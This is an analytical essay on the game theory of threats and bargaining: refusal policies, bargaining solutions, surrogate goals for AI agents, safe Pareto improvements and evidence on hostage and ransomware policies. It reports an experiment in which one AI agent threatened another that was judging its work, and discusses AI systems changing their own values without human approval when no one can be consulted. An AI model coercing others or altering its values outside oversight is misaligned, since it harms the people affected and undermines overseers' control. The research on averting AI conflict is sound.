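To use the formula, the target has to know the threatener's payoffs. Suppose the threatener would gain 20 if the target yielded and lose 5 by carrying out the threat, but the target believes the loss would be 10. The target then yields a third of the time, and the threatener gains about 3.3 on average. Threateners therefore have a reason to exaggerate how much they would lose by punishing and to understate how much they would gain if the target yielded. A target that knows nothing about these payoffs would have to refuse every time to be sure of not rewarding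 threats.

For a bluffer who will walk away after a refusal, *c* is 0, and so is the limit. For the man who enjoys blowing up cars, *c* is negative. If *f* is still 0, the limit is below zero, so even certain refusal wouldn't make him stop. A threatener can also reduce *c* with Schelling's lottery, which lowers the limit to about one in eleven.

To apply the rule, someone must also decide what share is fair. The court and the kidnapper have the same payoffs, and the formula gives opposite results for them only because of that decision. If it is fair for the thief to obey the law, *f* is 20 for the court. The limit is then 30/30, so the thief can obey every time without rewarding anything unfair.

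People don't need to agree exactly on what is fair. If one player in the ultimatum game thinks $6 is a fair share for himself, and the other thinks he should get $5, they still reach a deal about five times in six. Larger disagreements make deals fail more often. In real disputes over many things at once, the two sides might disagree so much about fairness that the rule would be almost as destructive as never giving in. An agent could reach more deals by adjusting its idea of fairness whenever others kept rejecting its proposals, but then others could change its mind by being stubborn.

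The threatener must know the policy before making the threat and believe that the target will stick to it. A target whose die comes up "refuse" will be tempted to roll again. Rolling the die in public might help, but a government that decided hostages' fates this way would be very unpopular. It might do better to let people see its record in similar cases.

If the target rolls a die for each demand and has a one-in-three chance of yielding, a threatener who asks three times before punishing will succeed about 70 per cent of the time. The target should therefore roll once and apply the result to any repeated demands. In the ultimatum game, this would sometimes mean turning down a better offer that the other player made for honest reasons, perhaps after learning something new.

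### How bargaining theory rewards the power to harm

Bargaining theorists try to calculate what each side should get, but some of their best-known answers give more to whoever can do more harm, which is a problem for using those answers to find *f*.

In 1950 John Nash proposed that two people who have to agree on a joint decision should choose the agreement that maximizes the product of their gains over what each would get if the talks failed. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended this theory with a variable-threat model, in which each side first chooses what it will do if they fail to agree, and the 1950 solution then determines the agreement. Each side therefore chooses the threat that will get it the best deal.

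When the two sides can pay each other, and payoffs are measured in money, the solution splits the gain from agreeing equally. Suppose the threatener in the running example can either leave the target alone or harm it, and the target can pay any amount to be left alone. If the talks fail, the threatener gets −10 and the target gets −100, a total of −110. If they agree, the total is 0, a gain of 110. Each side should get 55 of that gain, so the target pays the threatener 45.

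Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, showed that all the major solutions of this kind agree when such payments are possible. They called the shared solution the coco value, short for "cooperative-competitive", because it comes from splitting a game into two parts. In the competitive part, each player's payoff is half the difference between their original payoff and the other player's. In the cooperative part, each player gets half the sum of the two original payoffs.

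| Threatener's choice | Competitive part (threatener, target) | Cooperative part (each) |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the target alone | 0, 0 | 0 |
| Harm the target | 45, −45 | −55 |

A player's coco value is the payoff they get from the competitive part when both players play it as well as possible, plus the highest payoff available in the cooperative part. The threatener gets 45 from the competitive part by choosing harm and 0 from the cooperative part by leaving the target alone, so its value is 45 and the target's is −45. The target pays because the threatener could have harmed it, even though no harm is done.

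If the threatener could do twice as much harm, 200 instead of 100, its value would rise to 95. If the target had a perfect pain switch, that value would fall to 10. If carrying out the threat would do 200 in harm to the threatener, it would get nothing, because it would hurt itself more than the target. Schelling's example of the last slice of toast shows why comparing the harm to each side is a poor way to judge threats.

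Kalai and Kalai derived the coco value from five axioms. One is that gaining an extra option should never lower a player's value. They considered this natural for an arbiter who wants people to reveal all their options, but it is less appealing when the extra option is a way to harm the other player. They noted that the solution requires binding agreements and players who care only about average payoffs. Kohlberg and Neyman (2021), in *Cooperative Strategic Games*, describe the generalization to any number of players as a measure of what each player's position is worth, including their ability to threaten the others.

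That would be a terrible choice for *f*, though it may be useful for predicting what a powerful party can get. A target that treated 45 as the threatener's fair share would pay 45 every time, and anyone able to acquire a similar weapon would have a reason to do so. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* traces the problem to the competitive part, in which each side tries to maximise its own payoff minus the other's.

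### The ROSE value

The ROSE value, short for "random-order surplus extraction", is meant to remove this reward for doing harm. Like the coco value, it assumes in its basic form that players can pay each other. One player moves first, expecting the other to respond selfishly. The first player may pay the second just enough to get a more useful response. The second player can then pay the first to switch to whatever gives the highest total payoff, and keeps anything left over. The ROSE value is the average result over every order in which the players could move.

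Suppose the threatener can only harm the target or leave it alone. A threatener acting selfishly would leave the target alone and get 0, so the target has no reason to pay it anything. Both ROSE values are 0, however much harm the threatener could do. If harming the target would instead earn the threatener 5, the target would pay 5 to prevent it under the ROSE value and 52.5 under the coco value.

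Kalai and Kalai's example shows that the two values can differ even without an obvious threat. Two hot-dog sellers each choose between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. The first makes $3 per customer and the second $1. If they go to the same place, they share the customers equally. If each acts selfishly, both go to the beach and make $300 and $100. If the second seller went to the airport instead, they would make $600 and $80, which is more in total.

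The coco values are $440 and $240, so the first seller pays the second $160 to stay away. To find the ROSE values, suppose the first seller moves first. She goes to the beach and pays the second seller $20 to go to the airport, which leaves them with $580 and $100. If the second seller moves first, he goes to the beach. The first seller would make $300 by joining him, but they would make $440 between them if she went to the airport, so he can pay her to go there and keep $140. She does better by paying him to go to the airport instead, which leaves him with the same $140 and her with $540. The ROSE values are the averages, $560 and $120.

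The second seller gains only $20 by going to the beach but costs the first seller $300. The coco value gives him much more credit for that damage. His going doesn't count as a threat under the test for threats, since he would go whether or not it influenced her.

The ROSE value stops a threatener from profiting from a weapon that does the same damage whatever the target does, but not from one that goes off only if the target refuses. Suppose the threatener can set a trap that costs the target 100 and itself 10 unless the target hands over property worth 20. If the threatener moves first, it sets the trap and gets the 20. If the target moves first, it keeps its property, and the threatener has no reason to set the trap. The threatener's ROSE value is therefore 10, the same as if a coin toss had decided who got their way. Making the trap more harmful wouldn't increase this value, but the threatener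 still profits from having one.

It isn't clear that a solution should resist every conditional threat. A householder who will fight off anyone who tries to steal her gold is also making a conditional threat, because she makes burglars' payoff depend on what they do. A solution that had burglars ignore this threat would leave her gold unprotected.

The ROSE value can also underpay people who make useful things. If a baker would otherwise throw a loaf away, a customer who values it at $4 need pay him only a cent. Under the coco value she would pay $2. The baker could avoid this by agreeing on a price before he buys the ingredients, but that becomes complicated if customers don't know in advance whether they will want bread.

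When players can't pay each other, a game may have several ROSE solutions, and the players have to bargain over which to use. They could apply the same method to that disagreement, and to any that followed, hoping each would matter less than the last. Nobody has proved that this works in general, and a stubborn player could still hold out for a favourite solution. The threatener in the running example would much prefer the coco value, which gives it 45 instead of nothing. A target can't make it accept a different idea of fairness just by showing it the calculation.

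## Redirecting threats so that carrying them out does no harm

Whatever rule an agent uses to decide when to refuse, it will sometimes refuse a threatener who is committed to punishing refusal. The agent then loses 100 and the threatener loses 10, which neither of them wanted. The agent could try to make that outcome harmless. It would still give in as often as before, but a threatener who carried out a threat would destroy something that nobody needs.

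### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal is an added goal that draws threats towards something whose loss does no real harm. Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, according to *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies how to prevent catastrophic conflict between AI systems. Baumann named the idea the following year in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*.

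In Baumann's example, Alice wants money but cares more about staying alive, so Bob can threaten to kill her unless she pays him. She changes her goals so that she also strongly wants no platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across to exist. Bob can now threaten to make such a sphere instead. Alice may still pay him, but if she refuses and he carries out the threat, he makes a sphere and she stays alive.

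*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler example. A rival threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking a business unless its owner leaves the local market. The owner tells the AI agent that handles such decisions to care as much about the rival burning $100 as about the rival spending it on the advertisements. The rival can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting its way and the same $100 at risk. If the agent refuses and the rival burns the money, the business is not harmed.

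Suppose an owner in the running example has an agent like this. Burning the money leaves the threatener 10 worse off, just as hurting the owner would.

| What happens after a threat | As the agent values it | Owner | Threatener |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent complies | −20 | −20 | +20 |
| The agent refuses, and the threatener hurts the owner | −100 | −100 | −10 |
| The agent refuses, and the threatener burns money | −100 | 0 | −10 |

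The agent is as likely to comply as before, and the threatener is as likely to profit, but the owner loses less. If the agent gives in to a third of threats and the threatener punishes every refusal, the owner loses about 73 on average from an ordinary threat, but only about 7 from a threat to burn money.

For this to work, carrying out the new threat must leave the threatener no worse off than carrying out the old one. If burning the money would leave the threatener 15 worse off, and hurting the owner would leave it only 10 worse off, it will keep threatening to hurt the owner.

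The agent must also give in to both kinds of threat equally often. Suppose it gives in to half of ordinary threats but only 30 per cent of threats to burn money. The threatener then gains 5 on average from an ordinary threat and loses 1 on average from a threat to burn money, so it will keep making ordinary threats.

Finally, the threatener must believe that the agent has the new goal. Alice could pretend to care about spheres, but Bob might be able to tell. If she really has changed her goals, she has a reason to keep quiet about it, because telling people invites them to threaten her with spheres. Baumann therefore thinks it is easier to announce the change before making it. If Bob doesn't believe her, he will threaten her life, and she will respond as she would have before, so she is no worse off. Machines might convince each other more easily, since one might be able to simulate another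 accurately.

### How this differs from switching off pain

A pain switch lowers the most a threatener can extort, which gives the threatener a reason to look for another harm to threaten. A surrogate goal leaves that maximum at 100, so the threatener has no such reason.

A surrogate goal protects its owner from harm when a threat fails, but not from coercion. Suppose a threatener who is certain to punish refusals demands something worth 50. A target with a perfect pain switch would refuse and lose 30 from the punishment, while an agent with a surrogate goal would hand over the 50.

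Baumann suggests combining surrogate goals with other defences, and adopting them before the others. Threateners might want to punish an agent for committing to refuse threats, to discourage others from doing the same. If the agent already has a surrogate goal, they may direct that punishment at the surrogate too.

An owner who instructs an agent keeps their own values, so burnt money is harmless to them. Alice, however, has changed her own values. She now considers the sphere as bad as she once considered death, and it is harmless only by her old values. If caring about the sphere also meant being in agony when Bob made it, she would have brought back the suffering she was trying to avoid. An agent that cared about spheres without feeling anything would not have this problem.

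### Whether threateners would switch

A threatener who only wants to be paid has no reason to prefer a threat against the surrogate goal to an ordinary threat, or the reverse. Oesterheld and colleagues note that an agent could give such threateners a reason to target the surrogate goal by giving in slightly less often to ordinary threats. The drawback is that some threateners may ignore the surrogate goal out of incompetence, and the agent would then refuse ordinary threats that it would otherwise have given in to.

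A threatener who gains from the harm itself will not switch to threatening the surrogate goal. If Vespasian wanted Helvidius silenced, making a platinum sphere would not have achieved that. Bob might also threaten both to kill Alice and to make the sphere, to frighten her as much as possible. Baumann proposes making the surrogate goal unlimited, so that the bigger the sphere, the more Alice minds it. Bob can then increase the pressure by threatening a bigger sphere instead of her life.

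Surrogate goals could also attract more threats. Making platinum spheres is legal, unlike making death threats, so people who would never have threatened to kill Alice might threaten to make a sphere. In the running example, if carrying out the surrogate threat leaves the threatener only 5 worse off, threatening is worthwhile when the agent gives in more than one time in five, rather than more than one time in three.

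The owner can't easily get the balance right, because threateners differ. *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* points out that neither side usually knows exactly how attractive the two threats are compared with each other. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) mathematically models threateners who privately know how much they would lose by carrying out each threat, for example through damage to their reputation.

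Suppose, for example, that every threatener would lose 10 by hurting the owner, but half would lose 5 by carrying out the surrogate threat and the other half would lose 15. The average loss is 10 either way, but the first half will now make more threats, and the second half will keep threatening to hurt the owner. To get the second half to switch, the owner would have to reduce everyone's loss from the surrogate threat by at least 5, and the first half would then lose nothing by carrying it out.

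Baumann recommends choosing a surrogate that becomes easier or harder to threaten in the same circumstances as the original. Burning money meets this condition better than making platinum spheres, which could become easier as mining improves, but it still doesn't carry the same legal risk as hurting someone.

Bob may prefer to threaten Alice's life rather than to make her sphere, because her family also want her to live. Threatening her life puts pressure on all of them, not only on her. The family could adopt the same surrogate goal, but people whose goals only partly overlap may not want to share one, since each could lose resources to threats that would otherwise have been aimed at somebody else.

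### Caring about something arbitrary

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who proposed a similar idea independently, argued that an agent would not keep such a goal. Once Alice cares about spheres, she has the same reason to protect them from threats as she had to protect her life, so she could add another surrogate goal to draw threats away from spheres. She could also delete the goal so that nobody could use it against her.

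Baumann replied that Alice could also come to care about keeping her new goals. He admitted that it was unclear how to do this without also blocking changes she might later have good reason to make. He thought an agent that follows updateless decision theory wouldn't need to change its goals. It could adopt a policy of treating threats to make spheres as seriously as threats to its life, because that policy serves its original goals. This is the reverse of dying for a coconut, since the agent would give up something valuable to prevent something it knows is harmless. Anyone who thinks it is irrational to follow a useful policy when the act itself does no good will object to both.

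People can rarely choose to care about something arbitrary. Baumann mentions anger at flag burning as a possible human example, since the flag stands in for a country's success, but he doubts that anyone planned it.

An agent that really hated money being burned might also waste effort preventing it everywhere. Baumann's sphere avoids this because nothing like it occurs naturally. Alternatively, an agent could care about the surrogate only when somebody used it as a threat, but the agent would then need a reliable way to tell threats from trade, and philosophers have not found one.

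### An experiment with language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could respond to a harmless threat as if it were harmful. They used GPT-4 to generate 101 scenarios, then checked and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company called ScamCo threatens to spread damaging rumours unless a restaurant owner pays for a listing in its directory. In another version of this scenario, ScamCo threatens to burn as much of its own money as it would have spent on the rumours. Each scenario also has a version in which the threatener promises to do something pointless, such as spending money on baking pineapple pizzas.

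Some models seemed inclined never to give in, which would have made the test too easy, because a model that refuses every threat treats them all alike. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to ordinary ones. The researchers therefore adjusted their instructions until the models ignored pointless threats and responded to ordinary ones in more varied ways, so the results don't show how often a model would give in without such instructions.

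*Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) gives some other evidence of models dismissing threats. In its experiment, one AI agent threatened another that was judging its work. In 77 per cent of the cases where the judging agent rejected the work anyway, it said that the threat had no bearing on its assessment. This figure excludes cases where it approved the work.

Oesterheld's team tried four ways of giving a model the goal of preventing people from burning money.

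- **Simple prompt:** they explained surrogate goals to the model and told it to adopt this one.
- **Fine-tuning:** they trained the model further, on examples of responding to threats to burn money as it would to ordinary threats.
- **Three steps:** the model first decided whether a scenario contained a threat to burn money. If it did, the model rewrote it as an ordinary threat in a new session. In another new session, it responded to the rewritten version.
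- **Three steps with training:** this was the same, except that the researchers fine-tuned a model to do the rewriting.

Because the sessions are separate, the model decides whether to give in without the information that the original threat was harmless. With that information, it might be less likely to give in.

The researchers ran each scenario 20 times. For each method, they compared how often a model gave in to threats to burn money with how often it had originally given in to ordinary threats. Fine-tuning produced the closest match, the three-step method was almost as good, and the simple prompt did much worse. GPT-3.5 often refused to rewrite the threats, so its three-step results covered only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

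The team also wrote 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody had made a threat. A model should behave in these scenarios exactly as it did before it had the surrogate goal.

| Method | Approximate change in behaviour when there was no threat |
|---|---|
| Three steps | 1–5%, depending on the model |
| Simple prompt, with reasoning before the answer | just over 5% |
| Fine-tuning | 9% |
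| Simple prompt, without reasoning | more than 10% |

The three-step method does best here because a model that detects no threat to burn money answers the original question. Neither this method nor fine-tuning had much effect on responses to ordinary threats or on scores in tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. The simple prompt changed how models responded to ordinary threats. It also lowered Claude 3 Opus's test scores, mostly because the model refused more questions, but did not lower GPT-4's.

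The experiment shows that fairly simple methods can make a model treat a harmless threat like a harmful one. It doesn't show that threateners would switch to the harmless threat, because there was no real threatener. The models could only give in or refuse, and every harmless threat had an obvious harmful equivalent. In a real dispute, an owner might respond to hostile advertisements by running friendly ones, and it is unclear what response to burnt money would match that.

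The models are also old. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 in April 2024, two years before the paper appeared, and the other models they tested, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are from the same period. Newer models might follow the simple prompt better, so the ranking of the methods may no longer hold.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are an example of a safe Pareto improvement, a change to how people play a game that leaves no player worse off, however the original game would have gone. People can see that the change is an improvement without knowing how likely a conflict was.

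*Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) describes two countries that both want a desert containing oil. Each appoints a representative to decide whether to demand it. The table lists country A's payoff first.

| | B demands the desert | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| A demands the desert | −3, −3 (war) | 2, 0 |
| A holds back | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

These are the payoffs if both countries raise armies. Each prefers to raise one, whatever the other does, because an armed country can invade an unarmed one.

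The countries don't know what their representatives will decide, but both can tell them to raise no army and to treat a clash between two unarmed leaders who demand the desert as if it were as bad as a war. To the representatives, the new game looks like the old one, so they should play it the same way. Whenever they would have gone to war, two unarmed leaders now claim the desert, which leaves each country with 1 instead of −3. Every other outcome is worth the same as before. Each country must make its instruction conditional on the other giving the same one, since otherwise one of them could keep its army and invade.

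Oesterheld and Conitzer need to assume only that the representatives ignore any option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. The countries can agree to the change without estimating how often their representatives would demand the desert. If each representative did so one time in four, for example, the change would raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. Finding such improvements can be much harder than recognising them, and Oesterheld and Conitzer showed that no efficient method is likely to exist for games in general.

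In some games, only one side has to change its instructions. Oesterheld and Conitzer give an example of two robots that share a resource. One is tempted to steal the resource, so the other controls access tightly, which slows both down. The first robot's owner can forbid stealing but tell the robot to choose between projects as if it were still stealing under tight control. The second robot then no longer needs to control access, and both owners do at least as well as before.

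Each side also has to trust the other to follow its new instructions. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) studies promises that others can check afterwards. For instance, the players might promise to let the result of a substitute game decide what they do in the real one. They would play the substitute game first, and it would have no consequences of its own.

### Programs that renegotiate

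Oesterheld and Conitzer's players have no beliefs about how likely each outcome is. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025; first released 2024) ask whether players who do have such beliefs would choose a safe Pareto improvement. Their players submit programs that can read each other's code.

In one example, two people's AI assistants must agree on a meeting time. The first time is worth 3 to one person and 1 to the other, the second is worth 1 and 3, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants disagree, there is no meeting and both people get 0. Each assistant may hold out for its owner's favourite time because it expects the other to give way.

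DiGiovanni and his co-authors give each program a default way of bargaining, which it would otherwise have used, and a rule for replacing bad outcomes with ones that are better for both sides.

1. It checks whether the other program can renegotiate too. If not, it follows its default.
2. If so, it works out what would happen if both programs followed their defaults.
3. It applies its own rule and the other program's rule to that outcome.
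4. If both rules give the same replacement, it plays its part in that. Otherwise, it does what its default would have done.

If both assistants hold out for their owners' favourite times, and both rules replace a failed meeting with one at the third time, the owners meet then and each gets 1. In the running example, the rules could have the threatener burn some money instead of harming the target.

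DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that two programs with the same renegotiation rule never do worse than their defaults would have. They also proved that a player never expects to lose by adding such a rule to its program, if the player is certain that nobody will punish it for doing so. This doesn't show that players expect to gain from the rule, so they also assumed that indifferent players will choose to renegotiate.

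The players might still disagree about which improvement to make, and that would bring back the original bargaining problem. In a more flexible version, each program lists all the replacements it would accept, and the list can depend on what the other program would accept. If the lists overlap, a shared rule picks a replacement that is on both.

The main theorem concerns efficient outcomes, in which nobody can do better unless somebody else does worse. Under similar assumptions about punishment, players have no reason to choose programs that would leave either of them with less than they get in their worst efficient outcome. That outcome is worth 1 to each person in the meeting example. In the running example, it is a loss of 20 for the target and 0 for the threatener, which is what each would get by giving in completely. A player can safely offer this much because the other side gets no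 more than it would have got by giving in, so the offer doesn't reward stubbornness. The players may fail to agree on anything better.

### Why an agent might still not take part

A threatener with this protection would lose nothing, rather than 10, when a target refused. Threatening would therefore be worthwhile if there were any chance that the target would give in. A target that expected this would do better not to offer the protection.

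The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 research agenda compares this to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. The Center's researchers expect agents to take part only if doing so doesn't encourage the other side to demand more, but they haven't settled what that means. It could mean that an agent must demand the same whether or not the other side takes part. A stricter condition is that the agent must demand what it would have demanded if it had known from the start that the other side wouldn't take part. An agent that demands 60 per cent either way, but would have demanded only 50 if it had known that, meets the first condition but not the second.

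The researchers also think the more flexible renegotiation program needs reworking. It offers its fallback to any program of the same general type, however aggressively that program bargains, so the other side has little to lose by demanding more. They expect that making the offer conditional would fix this, but they have not yet checked this formally.

It also isn't clear how far the proofs apply outside the model. They assume that both players choose their programs independently, so they don't cover a commitment race in which one side announces its program first. They also assume that each side can check exactly how the other's program would have responded to programs it never met. The Center's researchers suggest that surrogate goals might make this check unnecessary, since others would only have to verify what the agent cares about.

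Agents may have to adopt surrogate goals before they make other commitments about bargaining. An agent that already has a surrogate goal would mind if a threatener carried out the surrogate threat, so it has a reason to keep its demands reasonable. Designers who settle the agent's demands first, expecting the surrogate goal to protect them, have less reason to keep those demands reasonable.

An early mistake could also rule out surrogate goals. Developers might sensibly forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then killed everyone who could give approval, the system could not adopt a surrogate goal. The Center's researchers suggest an exception for surrogate goals when the system can't consult anyone. They think advanced systems would probably adopt safe Pareto improvements without being told to, but they have found that current models are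 mostly poor at reasoning about these improvements, even with a lot of background material.

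## What policies of refusing ransom show

Researchers have tested surrogate goals only on language models, but governments have said for more than fifty years that they won't give in to kidnappers. The American policy dates from March 1973, when the terrorist group Black September seized two American diplomats in Khartoum. Its demands included the release of Sirhan Sirhan, who had killed Senator Robert Kennedy. When a reporter asked President Nixon about this, he said the United States would not give in to blackmail. The terrorists heard the news and hours later murdered both Americans and a Belgian official.

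The U.S. no-concessions policy began as an answer to a question about a single demand, according to *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* (Jenkins, 2018), a study for the research organisation RAND. Officials now defend the policy mainly as a deterrent.

### Why a government may break its pledge

Lapan and Sandler (1988), in *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, used game theory to ask when a government would want to commit in advance to not negotiating. Sandler and Arce (2003), in *Terrorism & game theory*, explain the model. The government first decides how much to spend on protection, which affects how likely a kidnapping attempt is to fail. The terrorists then consider their chances of seizing hostages and of getting what they want, and attack if they expect to gain. They may decide not to attack, fail to seize anyone, seize hostages and win concessions, or seize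 hostages and win nothing.

The government makes its pledge before it knows who the hostages will be. Suppose that refusing would mean a loss of 50 in nine cases out of ten, but 550 in the tenth, when the hostages are schoolchildren or a senior official. The average loss is 100, as in the running example, and giving in means a loss of 20. If refusing always meant a loss of 100, a penalty of 90 for breaking the pledge, perhaps in lost reputation, would make the government keep it, because giving in would then mean a total loss of 110. When the loss from refusing varies, the same penalty makes the government refuse in the nine ordinary cases but not in the tenth. The penalty would have to be more than 530 to make it refuse every time.

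A kidnapper who seizes people at random gets an important hostage one time in ten and loses 7 on average. But a kidnapper who can get an important hostage more than one time in three makes a profit on average, however sincere the government was when it pledged not to pay ransom.

Israel also had a policy of not negotiating, but it was prepared to trade prisoners for the schoolchildren terrorists seized at Maalot in 1974. In 1985 and 1986 the Reagan administration traded arms for three American hostages.

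Sandler and Arce list four conditions for the pledge to work and doubt that any of them holds in practice.

| Condition | How it can fail | The matching weakness in the theory |
|---|---|---|
| Kidnappers believe the pledge | The government has given in before, or would lose little by giving in | The commitment isn't credible |
| The government knows what refusing will cost | Kidnappers seize someone unusually important | The agent adopted its policy without foreseeing a case this bad |
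| Kidnappers gain only from concessions | They also want publicity or martyrdom | The threatener may gain by carrying out the threat |
| Protection is good enough to stop kidnappers seizing anyone | Some attempts succeed | Refusing doesn't stop a threatener from getting the power to do harm |

If publicity is worth more than 10 to the kidnapper in the example, it outweighs the loss from a refusal, and kidnapping is worthwhile even if the government never gives in.

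If protection were perfect, as the condition literally requires, the pledge would be unnecessary because nobody would ever hold a hostage. Imperfect protection also helps. Suppose the government gives in 40 per cent of the time, so that holding a hostage is worth 2 on average to the kidnapper, and a failed attempt is worth −10. The kidnapper then loses on average if guards stop more than one attempt in six. But terrorists can switch to other kinds of attack. Sandler and Arce note that after airports installed metal detectors in January 1973, terrorists hijacked fewer aircraft and kidnapped more people.

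A government could make its pledge to refuse ransom more credible by amending the constitution or by arranging severe punishment for officials who break it. *To Negotiate or Not to Negotiate, That is the Question* presents a later model that is less favourable to refusal. In that model, the government's losses grow faster than its opponent's, and strictly refusing to negotiate never reduces the government's losses. Because the models disagree, what has happened to countries that refused matters.

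### Evidence that concessions encourage kidnapping

Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, compared groups of countries that differ in how often they give in to kidnappers. They modelled kidnappings as random events with an average rate, and estimated when that rate changed. They found that from 2001 to 2013 kidnappers' successes in negotiation encouraged between 64 and 87 per cent more kidnappings, depending on the group of countries. For the whole period from 1978 to 2013, the increase was between 26 and 57 per cent.

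Jenkins gives their figures for how often a kidnapping ended in concessions.

| Nationality of hostages | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| United Kingdom | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| European Union, without the United Kingdom | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Ten countries thought to pay ransoms | 20.2% | 23.8% |

Before 2001, kidnappers of Americans won concessions slightly more often than kidnappers of people from the ten countries thought to pay ransoms. Governments other than the US probably made some of the concessions for Americans, but kidnappers had little reason to care who made them.

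Even the lowest of these rates may be high enough to attract kidnappers. At 10.4 per cent, kidnapping is profitable if the gain from a success is more than about nine times the loss from a failure. At 23.8 per cent, the gain needs to be only about three times the loss. A group that can earn millions from one hostage, in a country where the police rarely catch anyone, could easily meet either condition.

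Arin, Feess and Reich (2011), in *Negotiating with terrorists*, studied 1,448 kidnappings, hijackings and sieges in 125 countries between 1978 and 2005. Governments negotiated in about a third of these cases, and the terrorists got at least part of what they wanted in 16 per cent. The researchers combined the numbers of incidents, hostages and deaths into an index of terror. When the share of cases that a country negotiated rose by 1 per cent, its index rose by about 0.7 per cent.

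The effect of concessions was only about half as large, which suggests that talks that produce no concessions may be worse than talks that do. Arin and his co-authors speculate that negotiating at all gives terrorists hope. If so, a target that means to refuse should perhaps not discuss the demand. But governments may also negotiate more when they already face a wave of attacks. The researchers tried to allow for this by using data from earlier years, which left them with 240 observations. In separate analyses of three countries, negotiation seemed to increase terror in Iraq and Lebanon but reduce it in Colombia.

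### Why Jenkins doubts that refusal deters

Jenkins accepts that concessions can encourage kidnapping. After Brazil released 15 prisoners in exchange for the American ambassador in 1969, kidnappers seized more diplomats, and the government released 40 prisoners for the German ambassador and 70 for the Swiss. But he finds much less evidence that announcing a refusal prevents kidnappings. Uruguay refused, and guerrillas there kept kidnapping people, often for publicity and without making demands.

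A database that Jenkins used records 356 kidnappings of Americans between 1970 and 2016, compared with 149 of British citizens, 143 of French citizens and 108 of Germans. The United States and Britain, the two countries with the clearest policies of refusing ransom, therefore had the most citizens kidnapped. The number of Americans kidnapped also didn't fall steadily after 1973. It was 78 in the 1970s, 66 in the 1980s, at least 118 in the 1990s and 48 in the 2000s.

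These figures don't contradict Brandt and his colleagues, who claim only that there would have been more kidnappings if the United States had given in more often. More Americans than French people may also have been in dangerous places. To compare the risks, researchers would need to know how many people of each nationality kidnappers could have seized. The small number of American cases, an average of eight a year, also makes the effect of a policy hard to separate from chance.

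Two other studies that Jenkins discusses are harder to reconcile with deterrence. Loertscher and Milton, in a 2015 report published by West Point, found little sign that jihadist groups chose their victims by nationality. Mellon, Bergen and Sterman studied 1,185 Western hostages for the think tank New America in 2017 and found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and how many of its citizens kidnappers took. If kidnappers seize whichever foreigner they can reach and learn the hostage's nationality afterwards, they resemble the threatener who commits without checking whom it will meet, and a national policy can't influence their choice.

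The American policy also binds only the government. Families and employers may pay, and Jenkins worked on cases in which they did. When Argentina's government took a hard line in the 1970s, guerrillas turned to companies, and their demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. Uruguay's guerrillas had to rob about 30 banks to raise the $1 million that Argentina's could get from a single kidnapping.

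Secret deals distort the evidence too. If a family pays quietly, researchers may record a refusal while other kidnappers hear about the money. Any kidnappings that follow will make refusal look less effective than it is. Kidnappers may also believe in deals that never happened. In 2014 a group linked to al Qaeda released the American journalist Peter Theo Curtis after Qatar negotiated with it. Everyone involved denied that anyone had paid a ransom, but many people suspected it.

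Jenkins thinks that the level of kidnapping depends more on what happens to the kidnappers than on whether their demands are met. Families in the United States routinely pay ransoms, yet kidnapping for ransom isn't a serious problem there because the police usually catch the kidnappers. Fear of punishment may have less effect on people who are willing to die. Brandt and his colleagues found that deaths among terrorists generally did not reduce kidnappings, and they attribute this to the dominance of religious fundamentalist groups.

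### What refusal costs the hostages

Loertscher and Milton found that jihadist groups killed 47 per cent of their American hostages, compared with 12 per cent of other Western hostages. For British hostages the figure was 32 per cent. Jenkins thinks that the refusal to pay explains only part of the difference, because these groups were especially hostile to countries that were fighting them. But France was also their enemy, and they released French hostages much more often. According to Mellon and colleagues, more French hostages died after France began moving towards a policy of refusing ransom in 2010.

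The highest estimate by Brandt and his colleagues is that concessions encouraged 87 per cent more kidnappings. At the death rates above, a country that refuses and has 100 kidnappings would lose 47 hostages. If it gave in, it would have 187 kidnappings, but at a death rate of 12 per cent it would lose about 22 hostages. On these figures, refusal would save hostages' lives only if giving in made kidnappings almost four times as common.

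This comparison is rough, since the figures come from different studies and the policy may not have caused the whole difference in death rates. It also leaves out the people terrorists kill using ransom money. Jenkins suggests thinking of a ransom as the number of AK-47s it would buy. A government could reasonably refuse to pay in order to prevent those killings, even if refusing deterred no kidnappers.

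In the running example, a policy of always refusing is worthwhile only if it prevents more than four in five threats. A fall from 187 kidnappings to 100, or just under half, would be far too small. It would be enough for a target with a perfect pain switch, because the policy would then have to prevent just over a third of threats.

### Ransomware and laws against paying

Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays for the key. The attacker has already done the damage and can carry out the threat just by withholding the key, whereas a kidnapper has to do something further and risks a longer sentence by doing it. A refusal therefore costs the ransomware attacker almost nothing beyond what they spent on breaking in. If breaking in costs 1 per victim and a payment is worth 20, attacks are profitable when more than one victim in twenty pays, so nearly everyone has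 to refuse before attackers lose money.

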